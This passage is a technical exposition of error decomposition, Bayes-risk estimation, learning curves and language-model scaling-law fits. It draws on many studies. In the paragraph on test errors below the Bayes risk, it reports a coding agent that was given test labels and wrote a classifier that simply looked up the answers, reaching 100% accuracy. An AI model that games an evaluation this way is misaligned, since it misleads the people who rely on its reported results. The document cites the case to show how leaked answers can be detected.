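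Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (*Position*, 2025, revised 2026) argue that flexibility does not solve the problem. Even if a network could represent b, limited data and regularisation, such as penalties on large weights or early stopping, produce estimation bias. This bias can shift the predictions of every ensemble member in the same direction, so the members can agree on a wrong answer.

The recipe then counts the shared mistake as noise. A network that predicts its own variance usually trains on a loss whose minimum, at a given input, is where the predicted variance equals the expected squared residual. If f(x) is the true mean, m(x) the predicted mean and σ²(x) the noise variance, that value is

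σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26. This variance is called irreducible uncertainty, but 0.25 of it is the square of the model's own error.

### The synthetic experiment

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a function of one input between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.4 the curve oscillates rapidly and the labels have almost no noise. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise grows with x. An ideal method would show high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

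The deep ensemble did roughly the opposite on the left, where its networks missed the oscillations, predicted substantial noise although there was almost none, and largely agreed with one another. The problem persisted as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples, and the networks disagreed less even where their predictions remained systematically wrong.

The data were also thinnest on the left side. Under the distribution that Jiménez and colleagues used, fewer than a fifth of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 has about 18 points there to trace more than seven oscillations. More examples from that region would probably have helped a great deal, but the ensemble's disagreement gave little reason to collect them.

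Their second criticism concerns variance. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so they disagree only because their seeds differ. In the regression with 50 examples, gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution whatever the order of the examples. The members of an ensemble that varied only the order would therefore agree, even though the estimation error is 0.76.

To measure what the ensemble misses, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh training sets from the known distribution and trained 10 networks on each. With 100 examples per set, the total variance was 0.041, while the ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.007. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

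They repeated the exercise on records of New York taxi rides, which had enough training examples (1.2 million) to form 100 separate training sets. The total variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds, and the ensemble's estimate was 0.0083. The evidence that noise estimates are contaminated is weaker here. The ensemble's average noise estimate differed by only 0.0004 from a reference value of about 0.12, though the difference was larger where the model was more wrong. The reference value came from networks trained on all the data, so it would include any mistake those networks shared.

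### How much of the variance an ensemble catches

Jain and Bates (2025) give a more favourable account of ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They compared the uncertainty due to seeds with the uncertainty due to the sample, which they simulated by randomly weighting the training examples and retraining. Sample uncertainty was 11% as large as seed uncertainty on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), 30% on ImageNet (over a million photographs), 37% on 120,000 news articles and 66% on 900 images of skin lesions. A deep ensemble therefore captured most of the variance on all four tasks. They suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data.

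That advice needs care because their theory assumes that the class contains the true distribution, and their measure leaves out bias. More data can also shrink the seed component, as it did in the synthetic experiment of Jiménez and colleagues, so collecting more may help even when the sample component is small. Seeds do not always cause most of the variance. Neal found that the sample caused most of it in wide networks, while the starting weights mattered more in small ones. A team can check which component is larger by training a few networks with different seeds on each of several separate parts of its data, though the smaller training sets will inflate both components.

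### Replies to the criticism

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, acknowledges that an ensemble of overly simple models counts approximation error as aleatoric uncertainty, but argues that this inconsistency disappears when the models are expressive enough. This answers the concern about approximation error but not the one about estimation bias, since the networks in the synthetic experiment had four hidden layers of 100 units each and still missed the curve.

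In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) responds directly to Jiménez and colleagues, calls the results complementary, and proposes a test called epistemic calibration. It groups together all inputs for which an ensemble gives the same distribution of predicted probabilities. If the average prediction in a group is 0.7, the event should occur in 70% of its cases. When this holds for every group, the ensemble's spread correctly measures how far its members' predictions lie from the group's true frequency.

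A model can pass this test and still have a large bias for individual inputs. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a recurrence risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and every ensemble member predicts 0.5 for everyone. The overall recurrence frequency is 0.5, so the ensemble is epistemically calibrated with zero spread, but its prediction is off by 0.4 for every patient.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) objects that Jiménez and colleagues consider only objective risk, which scores the model against outcomes drawn from reality. The paper defines a subjective risk, which scores the model against outcomes drawn from the model itself. The disagreement is partly about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. Someone paying for data to improve predictions in use cares about objective risk, and bias adds to objective risk under either definition of the term.

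### The resulting mistakes in data collection

A team that mistakes variance for estimation error will misjudge the benefit of more data. In the stump example, the team would expect unlimited data to reduce risk by 0.014, but it would reduce risk by only 0.007. Averaging many stumps trained on different samples would achieve the full 0.014 reduction, and the team can get part of that benefit by resampling the data it already has. In the regression with 50 examples, the team would underestimate the benefit of more data, expecting it to reduce risk by at most 0.51 when it could reduce risk by up to 0.76.

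Mistaking bias for approximation error can lead a team to spend money on the wrong fix. A team that sees zero bias may conclude that its trees are flexible enough and buy more examples, although a single tree can never do better than the best tree in its class, however many examples it is trained on. If the team sees a bias of 0.25 in the regression, it may replace a model class that already has no approximation error, when it needs more examples.

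Treating ensemble disagreement as a sign that more data is needed steers labelling away from regions where all the networks make the same mistake. It can also direct labels to regions where the networks differ mainly because of their seeds, and where averaging more networks might be cheaper. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes cases in which only data from a different source removes genuine ignorance. A team can guard against shared mistakes by spending part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen examples, regardless of how much the ensemble disagrees on them.

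Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, but their results include exceptions. One exception came from the Laplace approximation, which puts a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network's weights. On the synthetic problem with 100 examples, it gave an average epistemic variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the variance they measured by retraining.

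*Mistaking learned variance for irreducible noise* leads a team to give up on a region or buy better measurements for it when more examples or a better fit would have been enough. The team can check first by labeling a few inputs several times, if independent repeats are possible. The spread among labels for the same input reflects only the noise. If that spread is far smaller than the variance the network predicts for the input, the predicted variance probably includes the network's own error.

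## Estimating the split from training error, test error and the best achievable error

A team with one trained model and one held-out set can measure training error and test error. If it also has an estimate of the Bayes risk, it can bound both the approximation error and the estimation error without retraining. These bounds are sometimes tight enough for the team to decide whether to buy more data.

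### Bracketing the best-in-class risk

The limits come from a double inequality about the best-in-class predictor c and the empirical risk minimiser e. On average over all training sets of the same size,

E[R̂(e)] ≤ R(c) ≤ E[R(e)]

The best-in-class risk, R(c), lies between the average training error and the average test error of e. The lower bound follows from the argument in Rosasco's slides that e has a training error no higher than that of c, whose average training error is R(c). The upper bound holds because no member of the class has a lower risk than c.

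The left half caps the average estimation error at the average gap between test and training error. It also means the approximation error is at least the average training error minus the Bayes risk.

Least squares shows how tight these limits are. Suppose 200 training examples follow a linear rule with 50 coefficients plus noise of variance 1, and the test examples have the same inputs but fresh noise (a "fixed design"). The best-in-class risk is then 1.0, all of it noise. The noise in the training labels varies in 200 independent directions, and a model with 50 coefficients can fit it in 50 of them. Least squares therefore fits a quarter of the noise, which lowers the expected training error to 0.75. The test labels have different noise, so the fitted noise adds 0.25 to the error there, and the expected test error is 1.25.

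The estimation error is 0.25, half the gap of 0.50, because fitting the noise lowers the training error and raises the test error by the same amount. This ratio depends on the design. If the test inputs are new draws from the same normal distribution as the training inputs, the test error rises to 1.34 and the estimation error is 57% of the gap.

Suppose the true relationship is curved and the best linear rule misses it by 0.5 in average squared error. In the fixed design, the training error, best-in-class risk and test error all rise by 0.5, to 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. The gap between training and test error is still 0.50, so it doesn't reflect the new error. A team that knows the Bayes risk is 1.0 can still detect it, because a training error of 1.25 means an approximation error of at least 0.25.

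The inequality holds on average, but the team has only one sample. With normal noise, the training error in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across samples. The held-out set adds more uncertainty. An error rate of 0.12 measured on 1,000 patients has a standard error of 0.01, as large as some of the differences the team wants to explain.

For a network that fits its training set perfectly, the left half of the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ R(c), which is true of every model class, and the gap between training and test error equals the whole test error. The Bayes risk is a better lower limit, since R(c) can never be below it. The training error adds information only when it exceeds the Bayes risk, and the 0.75 in the correctly specified example is already below it. For most overparameterised networks, the training error does not exceed the Bayes risk. The team can then estimate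 the excess risk from one run, but has to compare runs with different amounts of data or model sizes to estimate how it splits into estimation and approximation error.

### Estimating the Bayes risk

The quickest estimate of the best achievable error, or Bayes risk, is the error rate of skilled people on the same task. According to the website Bayesian Statistics, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has stressed the value of estimating the Bayes risk, often from human performance, when deciding where to direct effort. If people have the same information as the model, their error rate cannot be below the Bayes risk, so the most accurate group of experts gives the most useful upper limit. A doctor who examines the patient in person has more information than the record contains, and can do better than any model that has only the record. Once a model outperforms people, its test error gives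 a lower upper limit than theirs.

A second approach is to have several people label each example. With two classes, let η be the probability that a given input belongs to the positive class. The Bayes predictor is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), so the Bayes risk is the average of this probability over all inputs. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging min(η, 1 − η) over a sample of "soft labels", which are values of η for individual examples. The calculation requires neither a model nor the inputs, so a hospital could do it without releasing patient records. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.007 of the true Bayes risk with 95% confidence, however many features each example has.

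Nobody has exact soft labels, but the share of annotators who choose the positive class can stand in for η. With few annotators, this makes the estimate of the best achievable error too low on average. If η is 0.3, the true value of min(η, 1 − η) is 0.30, but a single label always gives an estimate of 0. Three labels give 0.21 on average and ten give 0.29. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) that this bias is always downward, and that it shrinks like 1/m with m labels per example when η stays away from 0.5. Near 0.5 it can shrink as slowly as 1/√m.

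Their main example is CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, grouped into two classes. The new bound on the error in the estimated Bayes risk is 0.00276, compared with 0.557 for the bound of Ishida and colleagues. The new bound assumes that the Bayes risk is at most 0.0005, the test error of a good network. Under that assumption, a simpler argument gives an even tighter bound, because an estimate that cannot be negative can be at most 0.0005 below the true value. The new bound is more useful for noisier tasks.

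Many real datasets have far fewer labels per example. GoEmotions contains 57,828 texts, typically with three annotators each. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) computes a range for the best achievable error on a two-class version of GoEmotions, and the estimators of Ishida and Ushio both give 0.0274, the bottom of that range. A team that relied on them would probably overestimate how much it could reduce its error.

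The repeated labels also have to come from the same process as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues found that the test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 was below their estimate of the Bayes risk for all four ways they grouped the ten categories into two. They first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set, but its error stayed below the estimate on newly collected test images. The likely cause was that the original labels came from searches for full-size images, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions and disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimate.

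A test error below the Bayes risk can also reveal leaked answers. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated text tasks whose Bayes risk they could calculate exactly. In one trial they gave a coding agent access to the test labels, and it wrote a credit-risk classifier that looked the answers up. The classifier scored 100% on a test set where the best achievable accuracy was 97.5%. Its accuracy was 96.1% when measured against the true probabilities.

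### Confidence scores in place of repeated labels

Often a team has one confidence score per example, from an expert or a model, instead of repeated labels. When Ishida and colleagues put a network's own probabilities into the formula, the estimates tended to be below the true Bayes risk in three of four simulated problems, because networks are overconfident.

The estimate can still be poor if the scores are first calibrated, so that 70% of the examples with a score of 0.7 are positive. In the earlier hospital example with recurrence risks of 0.9 and 0.1, a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimated Bayes risk of 0.5 instead of the true 0.1. Calibrated scores generally overestimate the Bayes risk because they can discard information in the inputs.

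Ushio and colleagues show that the estimate approaches the true value if the scores put the examples in the right order. Their isotonic method sorts the examples by score and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits one ordinary label per example. It then takes the smaller of p and 1 − p for each probability p and averages the results. The method's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to a constant.

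Ushio and colleagues compared such methods on real data, where the Bayes risk is unknown, using a procedure called FeeBee. It adds known amounts of label noise and checks whether the estimate changes by the expected amount. For example, flipping a random 10% of binary labels turns a Bayes risk of 0.05 into 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Isotonic calibration did well on most of their six datasets, as did Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. Sorting scores into bins worked well only with a suitable number of bins.

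Whether the order is right depends on what the scores are meant to represent. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' average scores to estimate the Bayes risk of accept-or-reject decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their estimates ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. These are estimates of the lowest error anyone could achieve by predicting the decision from the scores alone. A predictor that read the papers and reviews might do better, unless the scores capture everything relevant to the decision.

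Two extensions cover other measures of performance. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the best achievable balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. The balanced rate matters if only 1% of patients relapse, because always predicting "no relapse" then has an error rate of 1% but a balanced error rate of 50%. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) allows different weights for false positives and false negatives.

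### Estimates from ordinary labelled data

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a range for the Bayes risk from data with one label per example. As in the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, its error probability with plentiful data approaches 2η(1 − η), which is never less than min(η, 1 − η). Averaging over inputs gives the result that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967:

Bayes risk ≤ nearest-neighbour risk ≤ 2 × Bayes risk × (1 − Bayes risk)

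Solving the right half of the inequality for the Bayes risk gives a lower limit of (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2, where r is the nearest-neighbour risk. If r is 0.10, the Bayes risk is between about 0.053 and 0.10. It is at the low end if every example's label is equally noisy, and at the high end if 20% of the examples have labels that are coin flips and the rest have certain labels.

This range is valid only with unlimited data. In practice the nearest example may be quite different from the new one, and the formula then counts the resulting mistakes as noise. Dai and colleagues tested the method on simulated peer-review and credit-risk data with up to 4,000 cases. The estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true Bayes risk, especially in the least noisy versions, where the true values were 0.034 and 0.026. Adding cases improved the estimates only slowly, and removing irrelevant columns did not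 fix the problem in the least noisy versions. Overestimating the Bayes risk makes a mediocre model appear close to the best possible.

For squared loss, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (*The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, 2003) estimate the best achievable error by pairing each example with a close neighbour and taking half the average squared difference between their labels. On the line y = x from the binning example, neighbouring points among 1,000 examples have almost the same true value, so the result is very close to the noise variance of 0.25. Its standard error is about 0.014 if the noise is normal. The binned models trained on 1,000 examples had excess risks of 0.003 to 0.010, which are smaller than that standard error, so the team could not use this estimate to tell how much improvement was left.

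No method can estimate the Bayes risk from labelled data with a guaranteed accuracy at a given sample size on every problem. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved this for classification in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, and Devroye and colleagues extended it to squared loss. Suppose that each input is one of a billion equally likely code numbers. In the first case, a coin flip fixes each code's label in advance, so the Bayes risk is 0. In the second, a new coin flip decides the label each time a code appears, so the Bayes risk is 0.5. A sample of 1,000 examples almost certainly contains no code twice, and without repeats the data look the same in both cases. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. A larger sample would eventually contain repeats, but a problem with enough codes would make repeats unlikely again.

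Labelling the same example several times avoids this difficulty by supplying the repeats directly. The alternative is to assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. The estimate then converges at a guaranteed rate, but the rate gets slower as the number of input variables grows. Under the smoothness assumptions of *Learning to Benchmark* (2019), with ten input variables, ten times the data may reduce the guaranteed bound on the estimate's error by a factor of only about 1.2.

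### Reading the three numbers together

Practitioners usually look at the training error first. In their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville advise against gathering more data while the training error is high, because the model is not yet making use of the data it has. If the training error is low and the test error is much higher, they consider more data one of the most effective remedies. Ng calls the gap between human error and training error "bias", and the gap between training and held-out error "variance". Both terms have different meanings in the previous section.

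The inequality shows how far this rule can go. Suppose that the Bayes risk is 0.05, that training finds the empirical risk minimiser, and that the measured errors equal their averages:

| Training error | Test error | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.06 |

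With a training error of 0.11, the rule is right because unlimited data of the same kind would lower the risk by at most 0.01, so the team should change the model class. With a training error of 0.06 or 0, the rule recommends more data, but the benefit could be large or zero given these numbers. If the best-in-class risk is 0.08, unlimited data would lower the risk by 0.03 in both cases, although the gaps are 0.05 and 0.11.

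Even the clear case depends on a good estimate of the Bayes risk. If the team knew only the nearest-neighbour range of 0.053 to 0.10, the approximation error in the top row could be anything from 0.01 to 0.067.

Poor optimisation can look like approximation error. The hospital model from the first section had a test error of 0.12 and, in one version, a training error of 0.10. Under the table's method, these figures imply an approximation error of at least 0.05, but the true value was 0.03. Training had stopped well short of the minimum training error, and the inequality applies only to a model that reaches it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which is about classifiers that may decline to answer, recommends tracking training and validation loss to detect underfitting, and adjusting the learning rate during training to reach better solutions. A team should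 try this before concluding that it needs a different architecture.

Penalties on large weights also raise the training error. Rosasco's version of the proof accounts for this by adding the size of the penalty to the gap in the bound on estimation error. Image pipelines often distort images or switch off random parts of the network during training, so the logged training error is measured on a harder task than the test error. Re-evaluating the finished model on undistorted training images gives a fair comparison.

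If the test set comes from the deployment distribution and the training data do not, the gap between training and test error includes the effect of that difference, which more data from the training source may not reduce. A second held-out set from the training distribution lets the team measure this effect separately from the rest of the gap.

### A worked case: self-supervised image models

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) applies this kind of diagnosis to a system with two trained parts. In self-supervised learning, an *encoder* learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. A linear classifier, the *probe*, then learns from labelled images to predict the category from the representation. More unlabelled images help the encoder and more labels help the probe, so a team needs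 to know which part is causing the errors.

Dubois and colleagues divide the total error into four components:

- *Approximation error* arises if no encoder and probe of the given architecture could do the task well.
- *Usability error* arises if the self-supervised method produces representations from which a linear probe cannot separate the categories.
- *Probe generalisation error* is the cost of training the probe on a finite number of labelled images.
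- *Encoder generalisation error* is the cost of training the encoder on a finite number of unlabelled images.

Training extra encoders would be too expensive, so they change only the images on which they train and test the probe. They measure four error rates on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Each component is the increase from one rate to the next. The percentages here are invented to show the calculation:

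| Measured error | Example | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of a supervised network with the same architecture | 1% | Approximation: 1 point |
| Training error of the probe | 9% | Usability: 8 points |
| Error on images that the encoder has seen but the probe has not | 21% | Probe generalisation: 12 points |
| Ordinary test error | 24% | Encoder generalisation: 3 points |

Dubois and colleagues did this for 169 encoders from seven years of research, covering 28 training objectives and 20 architectures. Usability error was the largest component at first, and its decline accounted for most of the progress between 2016 and 2019. After that, probe generalisation error became the largest. Encoder generalisation error stayed small throughout, and approximation error was negligible.

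The components also helped predict which encoder would do best with few labels. With all the ImageNet labels, the SwAV encoder reached 76% accuracy and the MSN encoder 74%. With three labelled images per category, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN to 63%. SwAV had the lower usability error and MSN the lower probe generalisation error. Dubois and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the components and the number of labels. It predicted accuracy well for label counts they had left out of the fit (R² = 0.94).

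One remedy, shortening the representation, required no new data or training. A shorter representation gives the probe fewer coefficients to estimate, which lowers its generalisation error but tends to raise usability error. For one encoder, cutting the representation from 1,536 numbers to 384 raised the three-image accuracy from 49.6% to 57.9%, while accuracy with all the labels fell only from 77.3% to 77.0%.

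The evidence that approximation error is negligible is weak, because it rests on the training error of large supervised networks, which can be near zero regardless of the best-in-class risk. The main analysis also sets the Bayes risk to zero, so any error from ambiguous ImageNet labels is counted in one of the four components. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* treats label noise as a separate item and recommends measuring it with repeated labels.

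The small encoder generalisation error shows that the encoder works almost as well on new images as on its training images. More unlabelled images could still help, because an encoder trained on ten times as many might work better on both. Among the 169 encoders, the best one trained only on the standard ImageNet set reached 80.9%, while CLIP, trained on other data, reached 85.0%. However, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories made both generalisation errors worse, though it could improve usability.

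Most of the evidence about design choices is observational, because Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the encoders themselves and the others differ in many ways at once. Their estimators also require that the encoder was trained on the images used to train the probe. A hospital that takes an encoder trained on internet photographs and fits a probe to its own scans cannot use the method without modifying it.

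## Estimating the split by extrapolating to unlimited data or model size

Training a network on different amounts of data can separate the two errors, even if it fits its training set perfectly, because only the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. A team fits a curve to the test errors, extends it to unlimited data, and reads off the level where it flattens out. The estimate of that level is often very uncertain, even when the curve fits every point closely.

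### Fitting a learning curve

The usual formula for a learning curve is

test error with n examples = δ + α·n^(−β)

The team draws random subsets of its data, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, each containing the one before. It trains the model from scratch on each subset, measures every error on the same held-out test set, and fits δ, α and β to the results. The floor δ estimates the Bayes risk plus the approximation error. The rest, α·n^(−β), is the estimation error plus any optimisation error that fades as the data grow. Subtracting an estimate of the Bayes risk from δ leaves the approximation error.

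The binned models from the earlier worked example follow this formula closely. With four bins, the risk is about 0.2552 + 1/n, so δ is the noise of 0.25 plus the approximation error of 0.0052. If the team chooses the best number of bins at each sample size, the risk approaches 0.25 at the rate n^(−2/3), and δ is the Bayes risk alone. What δ measures therefore depends on whether the configuration stays fixed as n grows. A team can estimate the approximation error of a fixed configuration by fitting both curves and subtracting the tuned δ from the fixed one, provided the tuned models can get arbitrarily close to the Bayes predictor.

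The method goes back to *Learning Curves* by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), who wanted to decide which classifiers deserved weeks of training on a full database. They modelled the test error as falling towards a floor and the training error as rising towards the same floor. If both approach it at the same rate, their average equals the floor at every sample size, and half their difference is the estimation error. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the sum of the two errors is then a flat line and the difference is a sloping straight line, so a team can check the model before extrapolating.

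In the earlier least-squares example, the training error of 0.75 and the test error of 1.25 average to 1.0, exactly the best-in-class risk. With newly drawn test inputs, the average is 1.04, which is slightly too high.

Cortes and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Errors measured on up to 2,560 examples predicted both curves well up to 15,360. They then compared LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, with a modified version. After training on 12,000 of the 60,000 available images, the modified network was clearly going to do better, but they wanted to know by how much, and full training would take three weeks. From three points on the modified network's curve, they predicted a final test error less than half that of the original. They then ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

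Averaging the training and test errors fails for a network that fits every training set perfectly. Its training error is always zero, so the average is half the test error, and the team has to rely on the test curve alone.

### Why the floor is hard to determine

Suppose a team measures test errors at four sample sizes and considers two curves. One is 0.08 + 0.12·(n/1,000)^(−0.30), and the other is 0.20·(n/1,000)^(−0.157), which has no floor.

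| Examples | Curve with floor 0.08 | Curve with floor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.177 | 0.179 |
| 4,000 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| 8,000 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 80,000 | 0.112 | 0.101 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0 |

The curves differ by at most 0.002 over the measured range of 1,000 to 8,000 examples. With a test set of 10,000 examples, each measured error has a standard error of about 0.004, so the team cannot tell which curve is right. More data can remove 0.064 of the current error of 0.144 if the floor is 0.08, or all of it if the floor is 0.

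The two forecasts for ten times the data differ by only 0.012. A fitted curve can therefore give a usable forecast for the next data purchase but almost no information about the split. A curve with a lower floor and a slower decline looks the same as one with a higher floor and a faster decline until the error has visibly begun to flatten. In this example, the data term still makes up 45% of the error at 8,000 examples, even under the curve with the higher floor.

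Noise at the small sample sizes makes the problem worse. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work showing that error estimates from small samples vary so much that they distort the fitted curve. Repeating the procedure with several random subsets at each size reduces this noise. The team can then use a bootstrap, which means resampling the runs, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range of floors. It should also fit the curve without the largest sample size and check how well that curve predicts the error at that size.

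*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) proposes reporting a band instead of a single curve. The band contains the predictions of every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one, for example with a fitting loss within 1% of the lowest. In a synthetic example, two curves within this tolerance were extrapolated to 300 times the measured range, and their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 75.

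To find the band, their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted error at every measured size. Two opposite corners of a box then bound all the curves inside it. If even the best fit those bounds allow is too poor, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test. For a curve with three constants, such as δ, α and β, each end of the band in their example took under a minute to compute. The band does not account for noise in the measured errors, so a team still needs the repeated runs or the bootstrap.

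### Curves with the wrong shape

Under a power law, error always falls as data is added, and each further example helps less than the last. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) collects cases where performance instead gets worse with more data, and says many researchers would find this surprising.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common such cases are in *LCDB 1.1*. Their database covers 265 classification datasets, mostly tables of modest size. It records error at sample sizes about 9% apart, with 25 repeats at each size. On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, about 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, meaning that the error rose at some point or the benefit of extra data grew instead of shrinking. Their tests allow up to 5% false alarms, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

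The share depends heavily on the learning method. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, but 28% for a standard neural network, 38% for linear discriminant analysis and 58% for one type of support vector machine. For linear discriminant analysis, the error peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of inputs, as in the earlier regression with 100 inputs. In other cases the error fell, then rose and did not come back down within the available data. Some neural networks improved suddenly after a long flat stretch that a team could easily have mistaken for the floor.

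Power laws fitted the irregular curves badly, and the typical squared fitting error was more than ten times larger for curves that rose somewhere than for curves that did not. Rescaling the inputs made little difference for most methods, but standardising them removed most of the irregularities for the neural network, and scaling them to a fixed range removed almost all of them for ridge regression. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so tuning might remove more of the irregularities. If a peak remains after retuning, a team should fit the formula only to sizes well past it.

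Even a perfectly smooth curve can level off above the best-in-class risk. The earlier nearest-neighbour rule, for example, levels off well above the Bayes risk even though its approximation error is zero. The floor is the risk that the whole training procedure approaches as data grow, and it equals the best-in-class risk only if the procedure finds the best predictor in the class when data are unlimited. Smith and colleagues call the floor the Bayes error rate, but that is correct only if the class also contains the Bayes predictor.

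### The two-variable formula for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and their builders choose both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted one formula to both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and described their loss by

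L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where a and b are fitted exponents. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The largest model they trained to test their conclusions, Chinchilla, gave the formula its usual name. Other models have long since overtaken Chinchilla, but the formula is still the most common starting point.

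Hoffmann and colleagues derived this formula from the decomposition in the first section. E is the Bayes risk, which here is the unpredictability of text. A/N^a is the approximation error of networks with N parameters, and B/D^b is the remaining error.

The data term therefore contains both estimation error and optimisation error. These models saw each token only once, so D set the number of training steps as well as the size of the sample. Training stopped long before it reached the empirical risk minimiser. Doubling D gives the model both more data and more training steps, and the formula cannot separate the two effects.

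Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants published in 2022, the size term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083. The data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163, about twice as large.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. They found two faults in the published constants. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 15% too large for Chinchilla. The original fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, which one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper later confirmed. The three sets of constants give:

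| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The predicted losses differ by only about 0.05, but the data term in the refit is less than half the published one. Most of the difference has moved into E. As with the two curves in the earlier table, the runs determine the total much better than its parts. Under the published constants, unlimited data would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.163, but under the refit it would lower it by 0.075.

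The refit is also uncertain. Losses read from colours are accurate only to about 0.01, and Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03. Changing the data exponent by its standard error of 0.02 while holding B fixed would multiply or divide the data term by 1.75. But B and the exponent rise and fall together, which cancels much of this effect. Computing the data term in every bootstrap refit therefore gives a better error bar than combining the constants' separate standard errors, which would exaggerate the uncertainty.

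The two terms in the refit are nearly equal because of how Chinchilla balanced size and data, not because of anything special about language. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the formula gives the lowest loss when a times the size term equals b times the data term. The exponents a and b are almost the same in the refit (0.348 and 0.366), so any model with the best balance of size and data will have nearly equal terms. Chinchilla, with 20 tokens per parameter, was close to that balance. The 2022 constants would have put the best balance at about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods in the same paper.

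### How far to trust scaling fits

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and concluded that the original advice on balancing model size and data holds up. That advice depends on A, B and the two exponents but not on E, so it can be sound even when the split between the floor and the data term is uncertain.

Long extrapolations are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and searched each for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extrapolated to as much as 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the computing power needed for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting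 loss was 2% to 180% above the minimum. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that different choices of formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that papers often omit the details needed to repeat the fit.

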